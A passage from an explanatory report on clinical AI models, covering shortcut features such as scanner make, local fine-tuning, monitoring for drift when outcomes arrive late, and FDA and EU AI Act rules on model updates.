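The map suggests that the imported model would do badly on miners, but it does not measure accuracy. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the miners' tuberculosis was inactive and many miners also had silicosis. The heat maps show a shortcut in one example image, and none of the heat maps used images from miners.

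Terespolsky and colleagues argue that developing a model locally is better than fine-tuning an existing one, but they did not test the two approaches against each other. They reason that local data are too scarce for fine-tuning to work well, that a fine-tuned model can keep the original's biases, and that companies have little reason to invest in a disease as rare worldwide as silicosis. However, scarce data are a greater problem for a model built from scratch, which has more to learn from them. The Indian tumour study shows that fine-tuning can work with few cases, although outlining a tumour is easier to transfer than distinguishing two diseases that never appeared together in the original model's training data. The evidence from the miners is a good reason to collect and label local images, whether developers use them to fine-tune a model or to build a new one.

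### Local spurious features

A model tuned to one hospital can learn that hospital's spurious features. At Mount Sinai, for example, a model could use the make of scanner to predict pneumonia, because the wards and the emergency department used different makes and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

Relying on the scanner arguably does no harm as long as the local association holds, because it helps the model give correct average risks and nobody plans to use the model elsewhere. If the wards and the emergency department swapped machines, a ward patient with ambiguous lungs would get a predicted risk of 32.8% instead of 41.1%. That error is modest, but a stronger local shortcut would cause a larger one.

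Updating a model with local data can be enough for good average accuracy, but not for accuracy in every patient. A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains can perform equally well year after year at the same hospital while missing untreated patients. A sepsis alarm that relies on signs of doctors' existing suspicion can also perform consistently while giving them no new information. Local data solve these problems only if the hospital also labels the misleading feature and either tests the model on the cases where it misleads or trains the model to handle them.

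A hospital also can't count on conditions staying the same. The Michigan sepsis alarm failed when Covid-19 changed the mix of patients within weeks. The more a model depends on local routines, the more closely the hospital has to watch for changes in them.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A hospital learns about readmissions within 30 days after a month, but about three-year survival only after three years. Until then it can track what does not depend on outcomes:

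- the distribution of each input, including how often it is missing
- the share of patients from each group
- the average predicted risk and the share of patients flagged, overall and by group
- changes in scanners, software, coding or treatment protocols

A classifier trained to tell this month's patients from the training patients, like the one in Shen and colleagues' rule, can combine the inputs into a single score. But even between hospitals, that score predicted changes in AUC only weakly, so an alarm based on it should prompt an investigation, not an automatic update.

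These checks can reveal a change without showing its effect. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different policies on blood cultures, the test was ordered for 7.8% of all patients at one and 36.8% at the other. If one hospital switched policies, the jump in orders would be obvious at once, but the fourfold overestimate of risk would appear only in the outcomes. None of these checks can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and disease if the inputs stay the same.

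Doctors can partly make up for missing outcomes by reviewing a random sample of recent cases. For an X-ray, a radiologist's reading may be available within days. The sample should include enough patients from small groups, and some whom the model did not flag, because these include the cases it missed. When outcomes arrive, they need careful interpretation, because a successful warning leads to treatment that may prevent the predicted event and make the model look wrong.

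### American and European rules

In the United States, a manufacturer can get advance approval for updates to a medical device that uses AI through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (18 August 2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

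Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan can cover updates for every site, for individual sites or for a defined group of patients. The test data should be representative and come from several sites. The guidance's recommendations are not binding.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for medical devices do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

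Under these rules, providers of high-risk systems must look for biases in their data that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Checking for them often requires data on ethnicity or other sensitive attributes. The Act lets providers process such data in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, and the 2026 amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals.

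As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The duties for medical devices may still change, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit requirements where the law on a product already gives equivalent protection.
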